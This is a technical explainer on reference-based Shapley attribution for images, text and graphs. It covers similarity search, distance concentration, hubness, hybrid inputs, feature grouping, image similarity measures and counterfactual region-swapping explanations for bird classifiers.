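The paper interprets this as greater stability, which is true only in a limited sense. It compares explanations of different anomalies, which may well have different causes, rather than repeated explanations of the same one. Closer references also differ less from the explained input, so one would expect smaller attributions with a smaller spread even if the explanations were no more accurate. For one anomaly in the home, date features such as the month ranked highest with random references, while past consumption and weather ranked higher with similar references. The second explanation sounds more plausible, but the study has no independent record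 of what caused the anomaly.

The study also does not show that similarity search works for less orderly data. It flattened each window into a row of 480 numbers before searching. The temperature 12 hours before the forecast is always at the same position in the row, so two windows line up without any further decision. Two photographs of dogs, or two reviews of the same film, do not line up in this way.

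## Why are images, text and graphs harder than tables?

Each column of a table has the same meaning in every row. This makes it easy, in pairwise attribution, to find a similar record by comparing values column by column and to build a hybrid input by swapping values within a column. Positions in images, text and graphs have no such fixed meaning. The top left pixel may show sky in one photograph and a dog's ear in another. The tenth word of one review has no particular connection with the tenth word of the next. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, and the numbering of its nodes is arbitrary.

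### Deciding which parts to compare

If a row of six pixels has brightness values 0, 9, 0, 9, 0, 9, shifting the pattern by one pixel gives 9, 0, 9, 0, 9, 0. A viewer would see the same stripes, but all six values differ, and the Euclidean distance between the rows is 22.0. A plain grey row with the value 4.5 everywhere is only 11.0 from the original, so a search by pixel distance would choose it over the shifted stripes. Brightness changes more gradually in most photographs, but a one-pixel shift still alters almost every value outside perfectly flat areas.

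Text has the same problem. Adding one word to the start of a 100-word review shifts all the original words by one position, so nearly every position holds a different word. In a graph, even the initial order of the nodes is only a convention. The atoms in a 10-atom molecule can be numbered in 3,628,800 ways, all of which describe the same molecule.

Even with a good reference, we still have to choose a correspondence, which determines which part of one input to compare with which part of the other. Suppose a model counts the edges in a graph, and we compare a chain of three nodes with the same chain numbered differently. The explained input has the edges 1–2 and 2–3, and the reference has the edges 1–2 and 1–3. Both predictions are 2, so there is no difference to explain. But if we match the nodes by number, edge 2–3 gets an attribution of +1 and edge 1–3 gets −1. The hybrid inputs include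 a triangle and a single edge, neither of which resembles the chain. The attributions still add up to zero, the difference between the predictions, so the usual check on the total doesn't catch the mistake.

One remedy is to align the inputs first. Software can rotate and scale portraits until the eyes are in the same place, and other algorithms pair the tokens (words or word fragments) of two texts or the nodes of two graphs. This works only as far as the inputs have matching parts. Pictures of a dog lying down and a dog running have no exact pixel-to-pixel match, and one may show a tail that the other doesn't.

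A network trained to recognise objects tends to give a photograph and its shifted copy similar embeddings, so a search using embeddings can find the copy where a pixel search would fail. But the attribution method still has to swap pixels. A null baseline avoids this problem because a black image is black at every position, which is probably one reason null baselines are so common for images.

### When all distances look alike

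A search for the most similar input is useful only if some inputs are clearly closer than others. With many independent features, this stops being true. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, derives how quickly it happens. The squared distance between two points is a sum of $d$ contributions, one per feature, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. As $d$ grows, the sum grows in proportion to $d$, but its random variation grows only with $\sqrt{d}$. This gives

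$$\frac{\text{standard deviation of the distance}}{\text{mean distance}} \approx \frac{\sigma}{2\mu\sqrt{d}}$$

For independent Gaussian features with variance 1, the difference between two values has variance 2. The squared difference has mean $\mu = 2$ and standard deviation $\sigma = 2\sqrt{2}$, so the formula becomes $1/\sqrt{2d}$.

| Number of features | Relative spread of distances |
|---|---|
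| 10 | 22% |
| 40, a modest table | 11% |
| 768, a common size for text embeddings | 2.6% |
| 150,528, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels | 0.18% |

Cosine similarity has the same weakness. For independent vectors centred on zero, it varies around zero by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.036 for 768 features. The gap between the best and second-best match also tends to shrink as $d$ grows. Once the gap is smaller than the change caused by slightly rewording a sentence, the rewording can change which reference comes first. Lopez Fune used only synthetic data, which isolates the effect of dimension but doesn't show how strong the effect is in real embeddings.

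In the classic analysis, *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues proved that if the relative spread of distances goes to zero as features are added, the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest goes to 1. In their simulated searches among a million random points, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest with one feature, but only four times as far with 20. Correlation between features did not necessarily help. One dataset in which every feature was correlated with every other behaved almost exactly like data with independent features.

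In another of their datasets, by contrast, they generated up to 100 features from only two underlying random numbers, and searches worked as well as in two dimensions. Search quality depends on the intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the data vary. This is the main reply to the worry about distance concentration, because real images are far from random collections of pixels.

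In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated the intrinsic dimension of image collections from how quickly the number of neighbouring images grows with distance. This growth is faster in higher dimensions. To hold twice as many points, a circle has to be 41% wider, but a 40-dimensional ball only has to be 1.7% wider. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the estimates were between 26 and 43, although each image has 150,528 values. They also tested the method on pictures of dogs that a network had generated from 10 adjustable numbers, and the estimates were close to 10. If photographs behaved like Gaussian data with 26 to 43 features, their distances would have a relative spread of 11% to 14%, rather than the 0.18% expected with 150,528 features.

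Those estimates are probably too low. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) tested two common estimators, including the kind that Pope and colleagues used, on points drawn from balls of known dimension. Both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew with the true dimension. But the number of pixels made little difference to the estimates, so a true figure several times higher would still be tiny compared with 150,528.

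But a low intrinsic dimension doesn't make pixel distance a good measure of similarity. Shifting an image changes it in only one respect, yet the shifted striped row was further from the original than plain grey was. Real data can also show weak contrast between near and far distances. Beyer and colleagues searched about 13,500 images by colour, using 64 values per image. In 15% of the searches, at least half of the collection lay within three times the distance of the nearest image.

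Beyer and colleagues also point out that searches remain meaningful when the data form tight clusters and the query falls inside one. The right answer is then the whole cluster, since the order of its members means little, but pairwise attribution uses only one member as the reference. A search may reliably find photographs of the same breed of dog but choose among them almost at random, and each choice brings a different background and pose into the explanation. Before relying on a search, they advise checking on a sample of inputs that the nearest distance is well below the typical one.

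### When many inputs get the same reference

Even when distances vary enough for a search to work, the search can favour the wrong candidates. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) counted how often each point in a dataset appears among the nearest neighbours of the others. In high dimensions, a few points, called hubs, appear repeatedly, while many others never appear.

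Hubs tend to be points near the centre of the data or of a cluster. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, give a simple explanation for Gaussian data. In many dimensions, two independent points lie almost at right angles as seen from the centre, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between them is roughly the sum of their squared distances from the centre. With 100 features, the squared distance from the centre averages 100 and has a standard deviation of 14. Two typical points are then at a squared distance of about 200. A point whose squared distance from the centre is two standard deviations below average, at 72, is at only about 172 from a typical point. Chance variation in the angle adds or subtracts about 20, which is less than the difference of 28, so the central point tends to be closer than most other points to whichever input we are explaining.

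Radovanović and colleagues found hubs in most of the 50 real datasets they examined. The strength of the hubs had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of features and 0.80 with the estimated intrinsic dimension. Real images and text therefore have weaker hubs than their number of features would suggest, but the hubs can still be strong. One of the strongest cases was a set of 2,000 film reviews compared by cosine similarity.

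Salvy and colleagues measured the effect in the embeddings of four image networks. They listed each image's five nearest neighbours, then counted how often each image appeared in the lists. Without hubs, the most popular 1% would appear slightly more than twice as often as average, and fewer than 1% of images would never appear.

| Network | ImageNet: top 1%, times the average | ImageNet: never appear | Bedroom photographs: top 1%, times the average | Bedroom photographs: never appear |
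|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 12.6 | 20% | 16.6 | 31% |
| Inceptionv3 | 5.7 | 20% | 12.9 | 28% |
| DINOv2 | 4.4 | 10% | 5.8 | 13% |
| DINOv3 | 8.0 | 20% | 9.0 | 23% |

With most of these networks, at least a fifth of the photographs would never serve as a reference for any other photograph in the collection, even if we used five references for each. A few would serve as references for many inputs that they hardly resemble. Using one reference for many inputs makes their explanations easier to compare, but it gives up the close match between input and reference that the search was meant to find.

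Collecting more images doesn't remove hubs, because they come from the shape of the data. Rescaling the distances can. Salvy and colleagues compared several ways to do this, including one that works as follows. Let $\mu_i$ be the average distance from image $i$ to its own nearest neighbours, and $\bar\mu$ the mean of these averages over all images. The method replaces each distance $d_{ij}$ with

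$$d_{ij}\,\frac{\bar\mu}{\sqrt{\mu_i\,\mu_j}}$$

and repeats the step until all the averages are equal. An image in a crowded region has a small $\mu_i$, so its distances to everything else grow. Over all the datasets and networks they tested, this reduced the figure for the top 1% from 8.8 to 1.7 times the average, and the share of images that never appear from 20% to almost zero. Scaling every embedding to the same length, which gives the same ranking as cosine similarity, only brought them down to 6.0 and 12%. The purpose of the study was to evaluate image generators, so it doesn't tell us whether the rescaled neighbours make better references.

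Text embeddings have a further difficulty because language networks tend to place texts in a narrow part of the available space, as *The Crowded Embedding Space* (2026) notes. The paper argues that popular topics push niche ones out of search results. If so, a review of an obscure film might get a reference about a popular one. For searches between images and captions, *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) reports that rescaling works better than moving the data to a common centre.

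### Documents that are mostly zeros

A simple way to represent a text is to list every word in a vocabulary and write 1 if the text contains it and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the vocabulary has 20,000 words and two documents have 100 different words each, 20 of them in common. Each document has 80 words that the other lacks, so the vectors differ in 160 entries and the Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{160}$, or about 12.6. An empty document differs from the first one in only 100 entries, a distance of 10, so choosing the nearest reference would favor the empty document over the second one.

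In general, the squared distance is the number of words in one document plus the number in the other, minus twice the number they share. Short documents have an advantage because they add few words of their own. A 100-word document would need to share more than 50 words with the explained one to be closer than the empty document. Cosine similarity instead divides the number of shared words by the square root of the product of the two lengths:

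| Candidate reference | Words in common with the explained document | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related document, 100 words | 20 | 12.6 | 0.20 |
| Unrelated document, 100 words | 0 | 14.1 | 0 |
| Unrelated document, 10 words | 0 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Extract from the same document, 10 words | 10 | 9.5 | 0.32 |
| Empty document | 0 | 10.0 | undefined |

Cosine similarity ranks the related document above the unrelated ones and excludes the empty document, for which the formula would divide by zero. But it ranks a short extract from the document being explained first. The extract could be a useful reference for finding out what the rest of the text adds, but we would learn little from it about how the document differs from another complete review.

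Word counts also miss similarity of meaning. Lopez Fune gives the example of two sentences, one about a cat sleeping on a sofa and the other about a dog resting on a couch. They share only the words "is", "on" and "the", but a good text embedding places them close together. Embeddings are therefore the usual remedy for sparse text, although they bring back the problem of hubs.

Zeros also affect the attributions. The two 100-word documents agree on 19,840 of the 20,000 entries (99.2%), but 19,820 of those entries are words that neither document contains. Two documents with no words in common would still agree on 99%, so a high share of matched features is almost no evidence of similarity here. Matched features greatly reduce the number of evaluations, as Xu and colleagues described, but the 160 entries that differ still require $2^{160}$, which is far too many.

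Matched features get no attribution, so a word missing from both texts gets none, even if its absence matters. For example, a model may rate two reviews highly because neither contains "not", but only a reference that contains "not" would reveal this. Of the 160 words that do receive an attribution, 80 appear only in the reference. Highlighting the explained text can't show these words, so a reader needs to see both documents. With an empty reference, all the attributions belong to words in the explained text, which makes the result easier to display, although an empty text is not a comparable review.

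Graphs are sparse in the same way. A molecule with 30 atoms has 435 possible pairs of atoms but only about 32 bonds. Two such molecules that share no bonded pairs differ in 64 of the 435 pairs, while 30 unconnected atoms differ from either molecule in only 32.

### Mixing two real inputs

Even a perfect search would not solve the problem of hybrid inputs. Two real inputs can produce hybrids unlike anything in the training data, because the features of real inputs depend on each other. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three features in which the third is always the product of the other two. If the explained input is (2, 3, 6) and the reference is (1, 1, 1), there are eight ways to combine them, and only the two originals obey the rule. The other six are unlike anything in the training data, yet the Shapley value depends on the model's output for all of them.

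Evaluating impossible inputs can change which feature appears most important. *RelShap* explains a 35-year-old's rejected loan application using a table with columns for age and stage of life. KernelSHAP evaluated impossible applicants, such as a 35-year-old in the "older" group, and ranked stage of life first with an attribution of 0.23. When *RelShap* allowed only combinations consistent with the database, stage of life got zero and age ranked first. People can write such rules for a table, and chemistry limits how many bonds an atom can form, but no comparable list of rules exists for the pixels of a photograph.

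In medical images, the effect can reverse a diagnosis. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a network correctly labels as containing a tumour. Blacking out parts of the scan away from the tumour changes the label to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. An attribution method would give those irrelevant parts credit for the diagnosis. The errors are also biased towards "healthy", because the network tends to give masked scans that label.

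That experiment used black patches, and a real reference might do less damage. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) gradually replaced images with 11 baselines and found that some took the image much further from the data than others. But a similar photograph may not be among the better choices. For houses, a close reference should make impossible hybrids less likely, because Xu and colleagues measure closeness on the same features that the method swaps. An embedding search for images measures closeness in meaning, while the method swaps pixels, so two photographs of the same breed of dog can be neighbours in the embedding and still combine into a picture with two half-heads.

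Researchers disagree about how much such hybrids matter. Some want attributions to be "true to the data", which means evaluating the model only on realistic inputs. These inputs form the data manifold, the small part of the input space where real inputs occur. Others want attributions to be "true to the model", and accept unrealistic inputs to find out which features the model uses.

Suppose two features, $a$ and $b$, are always equal in real data. The explained input is (1, 1), with a prediction of 1, and the reference is (0, 0), with a prediction of 0. The hybrids (1, 0) and (0, 1) never occur. The four models below agree on every real input.

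| Model | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) | Attribution of $a$ | Attribution of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only $a$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses only $b$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Averages the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Erratic on unfamiliar inputs | 5 | 0 | 3 | −2 |

The first two rows are the best argument for being true to the model. If $a$ and $b$ come from two sensors and one of them is about to fail, an engineer needs to know which one the model uses. Conditional sampling, which considers only realistic records, would split the credit equally for all four models. It can also give credit to a feature the model never uses, because that feature is correlated with one it does use. Kumar and colleagues report that some researchers see this as a paradox and others as an advantage, because it can expose a neighbourhood code that stands in for race.

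The last row supports the other side of the argument, because the attributions of 3 and −2 describe behaviour that no user will ever encounter. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves more generally that when all the data lie on such a diagonal, one can change a model away from the data to get the desired Shapley values without changing its predictions for real inputs. Someone could do this deliberately. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and others, who built models that discriminated against people in real cases but behaved fairly on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP creates.

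Being true to the data requires estimating which inputs are realistic, and *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that errors in that estimate carry over into the attributions. A generative model can fill in the missing parts of an image, but *Back to the Baseline* warns that its influence is then hard to separate from that of the model being examined. Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22".

Pairwise attribution is on the model's side of this dispute. Sarpong and Commey (2026) classify the single-reference value function as a limiting case of marginal sampling, and note that marginal and conditional sampling agree only when the features are independent (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*). Neighbouring pixels and words are strongly dependent, so the two methods can give very different results on images and text. Networks may also respond confidently to many unrealistic images. *Solving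 adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) estimates that the set of images a network assigns to a concept has a far higher intrinsic dimension than the natural images of that concept. A confident prediction for a hybrid is therefore little evidence that the hybrid is realistic.

On the other hand, realistic hybrids don't necessarily make an explanation clearer. In the study of fraud analysts by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, the analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that drew each missing feature separately, which breaks every dependence between the missing values. But a clear explanation isn't necessarily accurate, and even one like that in the last row of the table could be easy to read.

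Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes little compute and leaves the model unchanged. They train a small linear function on the model's outputs so that the corrected prediction for a masked input agrees with the original prediction for the complete one. The corrected models gave better explanations of brain scans by their measures, and the method was competitive with more compute-intensive ones such as retraining. However, the training target is the original label even when the mask covers the tumour, where the label could legitimately change. They also filled the gaps with black patches, a placeholder word or average values. Hybrids of two real inputs might need a separate correction for each reference, since each reference fills the gaps with something different.

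### Grouping pixels, words and nodes

Exact Shapley values take too many evaluations to compute when every pixel is a feature, and sampling only partly helps. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so adding them one at a time in a single random order takes 50,176 evaluations, and most of the individual changes in the model's output are too small to measure reliably. Developers therefore group pixels into regions, tokens into words or phrases, and nodes into subgraphs, and treat each group as one feature. Sridhar and colleagues divide each image into 16 patches, so the exact calculation takes 65,536 evaluations, or about 11 minutes at a hundredth of a second each. Integrated gradients doesn't need grouping to limit computation, because its number of steps doesn't depend on the number of pixels, but a reader may still prefer a result for "the left ear" to one for several thousand pixels.

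Grouping also makes hybrids less strange. If each pixel comes from one of two photographs at random, about 50,000 pairs of neighbouring pixels will come from different photographs. With a grid of 16 square patches, the number falls to about 670, all along the edges of the patches. Even so, Sridhar and colleagues found substantial bias with patches of this size.

The choice of groups changes the attributions, even when the model and both instances stay the same. Suppose a model returns 1 if a review contains at least one of the words "superb", "gripping" and "loved", and 0 otherwise. The explained review has all three and the reference has none. As separate features, each word gets 1/3. If we treat "superb and gripping" as one phrase, the phrase and "loved" each get 1/2, so the total for "superb" and "gripping" drops from 2/3 to 1/2.

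If a model's features contribute separately or interact only in pairs, a group gets exactly the sum of its members' attributions. The group's attribution can differ from that sum when three or more features interact, with at least two of them inside the group and at least one outside. Image and text networks probably contain many such interactions, since a face consists of more than two features and the meaning of a phrase often depends on several words.

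Kumar and colleagues show how this could affect a fairness audit. In their example, which uses conditional sampling, a table contains a sensitive feature and an exact copy under a harmless name. Removing the copy changes the attributions of all the other features, even if the model's prediction for every real person stays the same. Two auditors could therefore report different figures for the same decisions, depending on whether they count the copy as a separate feature.

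In a pairwise explanation, the groups also have to fit both inputs. If we draw a region around a dog's head in the explained image, the same region in the reference may contain grass and half an ear, and the attribution then measures the effect of replacing a head with that mixture. Square patches aren't fitted to either image, but they cut through objects in both. In text, a phrase can be replaced with a longer or shorter one once someone has decided which phrases correspond. In a graph, removing a subgraph also cuts the edges that connect it to the rest of the graph.

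Large groups rarely match completely, because one differing pixel makes a whole patch count as different. If 90% of the pixels matched, independently of each other, a block of 16 pixels would match completely only 19% of the time. Using larger groups therefore reduces the number of features to evaluate, but it also removes many of the matched features that made pairwise explanations of houses short. One compromise is the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. It divides the difference among the groups and then divides each group's share among its members, so a developer can show the result for a whole region and add detail where a reader asks for it.

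## How is a similar reference image found?

Finding a reference image requires a collection of candidates, such as the training set, and a measure of how similar each candidate is to the explained image. Most existing measures come from other work, such as checking compressed photographs or the output of image generators. Their developers test them against human judgement, usually by showing people an image and two altered versions of it and asking which version looks more like the original. *LipSim* (2023) describes this test and a second one, in which people say whether two images look the same or different.

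### Measures of image similarity

The simplest measure is pixel distance:

$$d(x, r) = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - r_i)^2}$$

Pixelwise distance compares each pixel only with the pixel at the same position, so plain grey came out closer to a row of stripes than a shifted copy of the stripes did.

The structural similarity index (SSIM), which dates from 2004, compares small windows of the two images instead of single pixels. For two windows at the same position, with average brightness $\mu$, variance $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xr}$, it is

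$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_r + c_1}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_r^2 + c_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{xr} + c_2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_r^2 + c_2}$$

The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

SSIM is not very sensitive to lighting. Adding 3 to every pixel of the stripes 0, 9, 0, 9, 0, 9 keeps the pattern the same and only lowers the score from 1 to 0.88. But SSIM handles a shift no better than pixel distance does. The shifted stripes have the same mean (4.5) and variance (20.25) as the original, but the covariance between the two is −20.25, so the score is −1, the lowest possible. Plain grey scores about 0, so it again ranks above the shifted copy.

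Pixel distance and SSIM both match people's judgments fairly well on the task they were designed for. *ML-CLIPSim* (2026) reports how closely versions of each correlate with people's quality ratings on two collections of distorted photographs, TID2013 and LIVE. Depending on the type of correlation, a score based on pixel distance reached 0.50 to 0.69 on TID2013 and 0.68 to 0.87 on LIVE. A version of SSIM that works at several scales reached 0.61 to 0.83 on TID2013 and 0.80 to 0.95 on LIVE. However, these tests compared each distorted photograph with its own original, so the pixels lined up. A search for a reference image compares different photographs, whose pixels don't line up.

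Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), from 2018, passes both images through a network trained to recognise objects. At each layer $l$, the network represents an image as a grid of $H_l \times W_l$ positions with a vector at each one. LPIPS scales these vectors to length one, written $\hat{y}$, and compares them:

$$d(x, r) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \bigl\lVert w_l \odot \bigl(\hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw}(x) - \hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw}(r)\bigr) \bigr\rVert^2$$

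The weights $w_l$ determine how much each entry of the vectors counts, and they come from human judgements of small distorted patches. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives a ceiling of 83% on this two-choice test, set by people's own consistency. Positions in the deeper layers cover large areas of the image, so a small shift matters less than it does for pixels. But LPIPS still compares each position with the same position in the other image, so a dog on the left of one image won't line up with a dog on the right of the other. On TID2013 and LIVE, LPIPS did slightly worse than multi-scale SSIM.

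DreamSim (2023) compares whole images. *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024) explains that DreamSim joins the embeddings from three networks into one vector and adjusts the networks to fit human judgements. The distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors.

The human judgements come from NIGHTS, a dataset of 20,019 sets of three images, each set containing an image and two variations of it, according to *DiffSim* (2024). DreamSim represents each image as a single vector, so it can compare two images without matching them position by position. This is useful for textures. Two crops of the same gravel have no stones in matching positions, yet people see them as alike. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) tested this on 10,000 pairs of crops from real textures and, for each method of generating imitations,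 10,000 pairs of a real crop and an imitation. DreamSim rated the real pairs as closest more consistently than LPIPS or another learned measure did.

The three networks inside DreamSim include CLIP, which learned to match photographs with their captions, and DINO, which learned from photographs without labels. Many developers search directly with CLIP or DINO embeddings, using cosine similarity. CLIP embeddings probably capture little of what captions leave out, such as the exact position of a paw. *The Image Reconstruction Game* (2026) excluded SSIM, LPIPS, DINO and CLIP from its evaluation because earlier studies had found that they diverge from people's judgements. This may matter less in some applications, as *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) reports similar results with CLIP and DreamSim. The choice of starting network also seems to matter less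 after training on human judgements. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), all the networks had similar accuracy on NIGHTS after this training, although the accuracy of single-network versions of DreamSim fell almost to zero when images had tiny changes designed to fool the networks.

### Similar in what respect?

A more recent test suggests that a single similarity score is inadequate, however well trained. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) collected about a million judgements of which of three images differed most in a given respect, such as lighting, pose or background. The table shows how often each measure's choice matched that of a randomly selected person.

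| Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% |
| LPIPS | 46.2% |
| DreamSim | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best existing model tested | 58.4% |
| The model trained by Wang and colleagues | 64.7% |
| Another person | 67.5% |

LPIPS and DreamSim do badly partly because their scores stay the same whichever kind of similarity the question is about, while people's answers change. Two photographs of cows, for example, can match in colour but differ in pose. A measure could also score higher than the last row. If four out of five people choose the same image, two people drawn at random agree 68% of the time, but a measure that always picks the majority's choice agrees with 80% of them. Even the best model therefore has more room for improvement than the 2.8-point gap suggests.

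Finding a reference for pairwise attribution requires deciding which similarities it should have. To explain why a classifier chose one bird species over another, the reference should show the other species in the same pose and against the same background. Otherwise, part of the attribution would go to differences in pose and background. The model trained by Wang and colleagues lets users describe in words which aspect of the images to compare, and they used it to search 1.7 million photographs by one aspect at a time. It doesn't separate the aspects completely. When they asked it to compare only the number of objects, it rated a pair of ducks as more similar to another pair of ducks than to pairs of other things. It also needs a separate index of the collection for each aspect. Wang and colleagues did not use the model to choose references for attribution.

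### The model's own embedding or an outside one

Another option is to search with the model whose prediction we want to explain. Its last layer before the output represents each image $x$ by a vector $h(x)$, and we can choose the reference $r$ that minimizes the distance $\lVert h(x) - h(r) \rVert$. This finds images that the model represents similarly, whereas an outside embedding such as DreamSim finds images that look similar to people.

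The classifier's own embedding and DreamSim can give very different reference images. Suppose a bird classifier recognises gulls mainly by the water behind them, and we want to explain its prediction for a gull at sea. The nearest image of another class in the classifier's embedding may well be another seabird at sea. Much of the water then matches, so it receives little attribution, and the explanation hides the model's reliance on it. DreamSim might instead return a white bird of similar shape on a lawn, and comparing the gull with that image would show that the water matters.

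The model's own embedding also tends to find references with nearly the same prediction. In most classifiers, the score for a class before conversion to a probability is a weighted sum of the entries of $h(x)$, plus a constant. With weights $w$, this gives

$$|f(x) - f(r)| \le \lVert w \rVert\, \lVert h(x) - h(r) \rVert$$

A very close neighbour has almost the same score as the image being explained, so there is little difference to attribute. Restricting the search to images of another class avoids this problem. The search then returns an image near the model's decision boundary, which is useful to a developer who wants to know which small differences change the decision. But a reader may not see why the image counts as similar.

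Classifiers are not trained to judge similarity as people do. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained networks with the same architecture on different mixtures of predicting an image's label and modelling what images look like. They compared the networks with people on six tests, including perceptual similarity and the use of shape rather than texture. On every test, a network trained on a mixture, often about half and half, was more human-like than those trained on either objective alone.

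An outside embedding therefore seems a better default for an explanation that someone will read, along with a check that the model gives the reference a different class. The evidence for this is indirect, because none of these studies computed attributions for the same images with references from both kinds of embedding.

### Swapping regions with an image of another class

After the search finds a reference, the correspondence problem remains. The most developed solutions come from research on contrasting images of birds.

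In an early example, *Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) explained in words why a bird did not belong to another species. It took the most similar image from the other species, generated phrases describing it, and chose the phrase that fitted the original image worst. For instance, it explained that a crested auklet was not a red-faced cormorant because the bird did not have a long flat bill. However, a separate language network wrote the phrases, so they may not reflect what the classifier used.

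In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) raise this objection and use the classifier itself instead. They call the contrasting reference a distractor image. The first part of the classifier turns each photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each containing a vector of 512 numbers. Their method replaces one cell of the explained image with one cell of the distractor and runs the rest of the classifier on the result. It tries all 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible swaps and keeps the one that most increases the probability of the distractor's class. It keeps adding swaps this way until the predicted class changes.

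If $u(x)$ and $u(r)$ are the two grids, the modified grid is

$$z = (1 - a) \circ u(x) + a \circ P\,u(r)$$

The vector $a$ has a 1 for each replaced cell and a 0 for the others, and the matrix $P$ rearranges the distractor's cells. So $z$ is a hybrid input, though it is mixed inside the network, and $P$ is the correspondence. With a table, $P$ would leave every column in place, but with images the search has to find $P$.

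In a collection of 200 bird species, changing the prediction took an average of 5.3 swaps when the reference came from a species with similar attributes, such as colouring, and 7.4 when it came from a random species. Goyal and colleagues also found that the most important cell in the explained image stayed the same 78% of the time across references from one species, but only 42% of the time across references from different species. This suggests that a search can pick almost at random among close neighbours of the same class, usually without changing which cell matters most.

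The two swapped regions matched less convincingly, showing the same body part in only 20% of cases. In one example, the method replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. Such a swap may well change the prediction, but a reader learns little from it about how the two species differ.

To see whether the explanations helped people, Goyal and colleagues taught 26 graduate students in machine learning to tell pairs of bird species apart. Each session had 9 training images and 5 test images. After a wrong answer in training, some students saw the swapped regions in both birds. Others saw a heat map from GradCAM, a method that highlights important regions without a reference, and the rest were told only that the answer was wrong.

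| Feedback after a wrong answer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Swapped regions in both birds | 78.77% |
| GradCAM heat map | 74.29% |
| No explanation | 71.09% |

The differences are in the expected direction but weak. The advantage over no explanation was significant only at an 87% confidence level, and the advantage over GradCAM only at 51%, which is hardly any evidence. People with no knowledge of machine learning improved more, from 61.7% to 72.4%, but there were only nine of them.

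### Matching the parts first

Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, added a second network whose only job is to judge whether two cells show the same part. If $e_i$ is this network's vector for cell $i$ of the explained image and $e'_j$ its vector for cell $j$ of the distractor, the probability that they match is

$$m_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_i \cdot e'_j / \tau)}{\sum_k \exp(e_i \cdot e'_k / \tau)}$$

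They set $\tau$ to 0.1, which makes small differences in similarity count for a lot. The method then chooses the swap with the highest value of

$$\log p_{ij} + \lambda \log m_{ij}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of the distractor's class after the swap and $\lambda$ is 0.4.

Suppose a cell shows the explained bird's beak, and the distractor has only three cells, which show a beak, an eye and a leg. Their similarities to that cell are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, which give matching probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Suppose swapping in the other beak raises the probability of the other species to 0.3, and swapping in the leg raises it to 0.5. Goyal and colleagues' rule would choose the leg. With the matching term, the beak scores −1.26 and the leg −2.35, so the method chooses the beak.

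The second change was to take cells from several distractor images of the same species, since the relevant part may be hidden in a single photograph or shown from the wrong angle. Trying every cell of every distractor took about ten times as long. Vandenhende and colleagues therefore used the matching probabilities, which are quick to compute, to discard 90% of the candidate swaps before running the classifier. The table shows the results for birds.

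| Method | Swaps that match the same body part | Swaps needed | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | 8.3% | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| With part matching | 22.0% | 6.8 | 1.02 |
| With several distractors | 13.8% | 3.5 | 9.98 |
| With both | 36.0% | 3.8 | 10.82 |
| With both, after discarding 90% | 35.3% | 3.9 | 1.15 |

Part matching alone increased the number of swaps because it rules out some that are effective but meaningless. Using several distractor images reduced the number by more than part matching increased it. The original method's 8.3% is lower than the 20% that Goyal and colleagues reported, perhaps because Vandenhende and colleagues chose distractor images at random rather than by pose.

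The best figure is only 36%, but the measure is strict because each body part has one marked point, and a swap that uses a neighbouring cell counts as a mismatch even if that cell also shows the part. On photographs of dogs, part matching also improved, from 3.7% to 16.4%, but the number of swaps rose slightly, from 6.3 to 6.6. The method fails most often with unusual-looking birds and with photographs that cut off the relevant part, which leaves no correct match to find.

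These experiments also show that a classifier's own embedding can be poor at matching corresponding parts. With the bird classifier as the matching network and a single distractor, the swapped regions showed the same part in only 10.1% of cases. The figure was 22.0% with a network trained on unlabelled photographs and 22.2% with one trained on labelled body parts. Matching requires similar vectors for all beaks, but Vandenhende and colleagues explain that the classifier learned to tell one kind of beak from another, so it gives beaks of different species different vectors.

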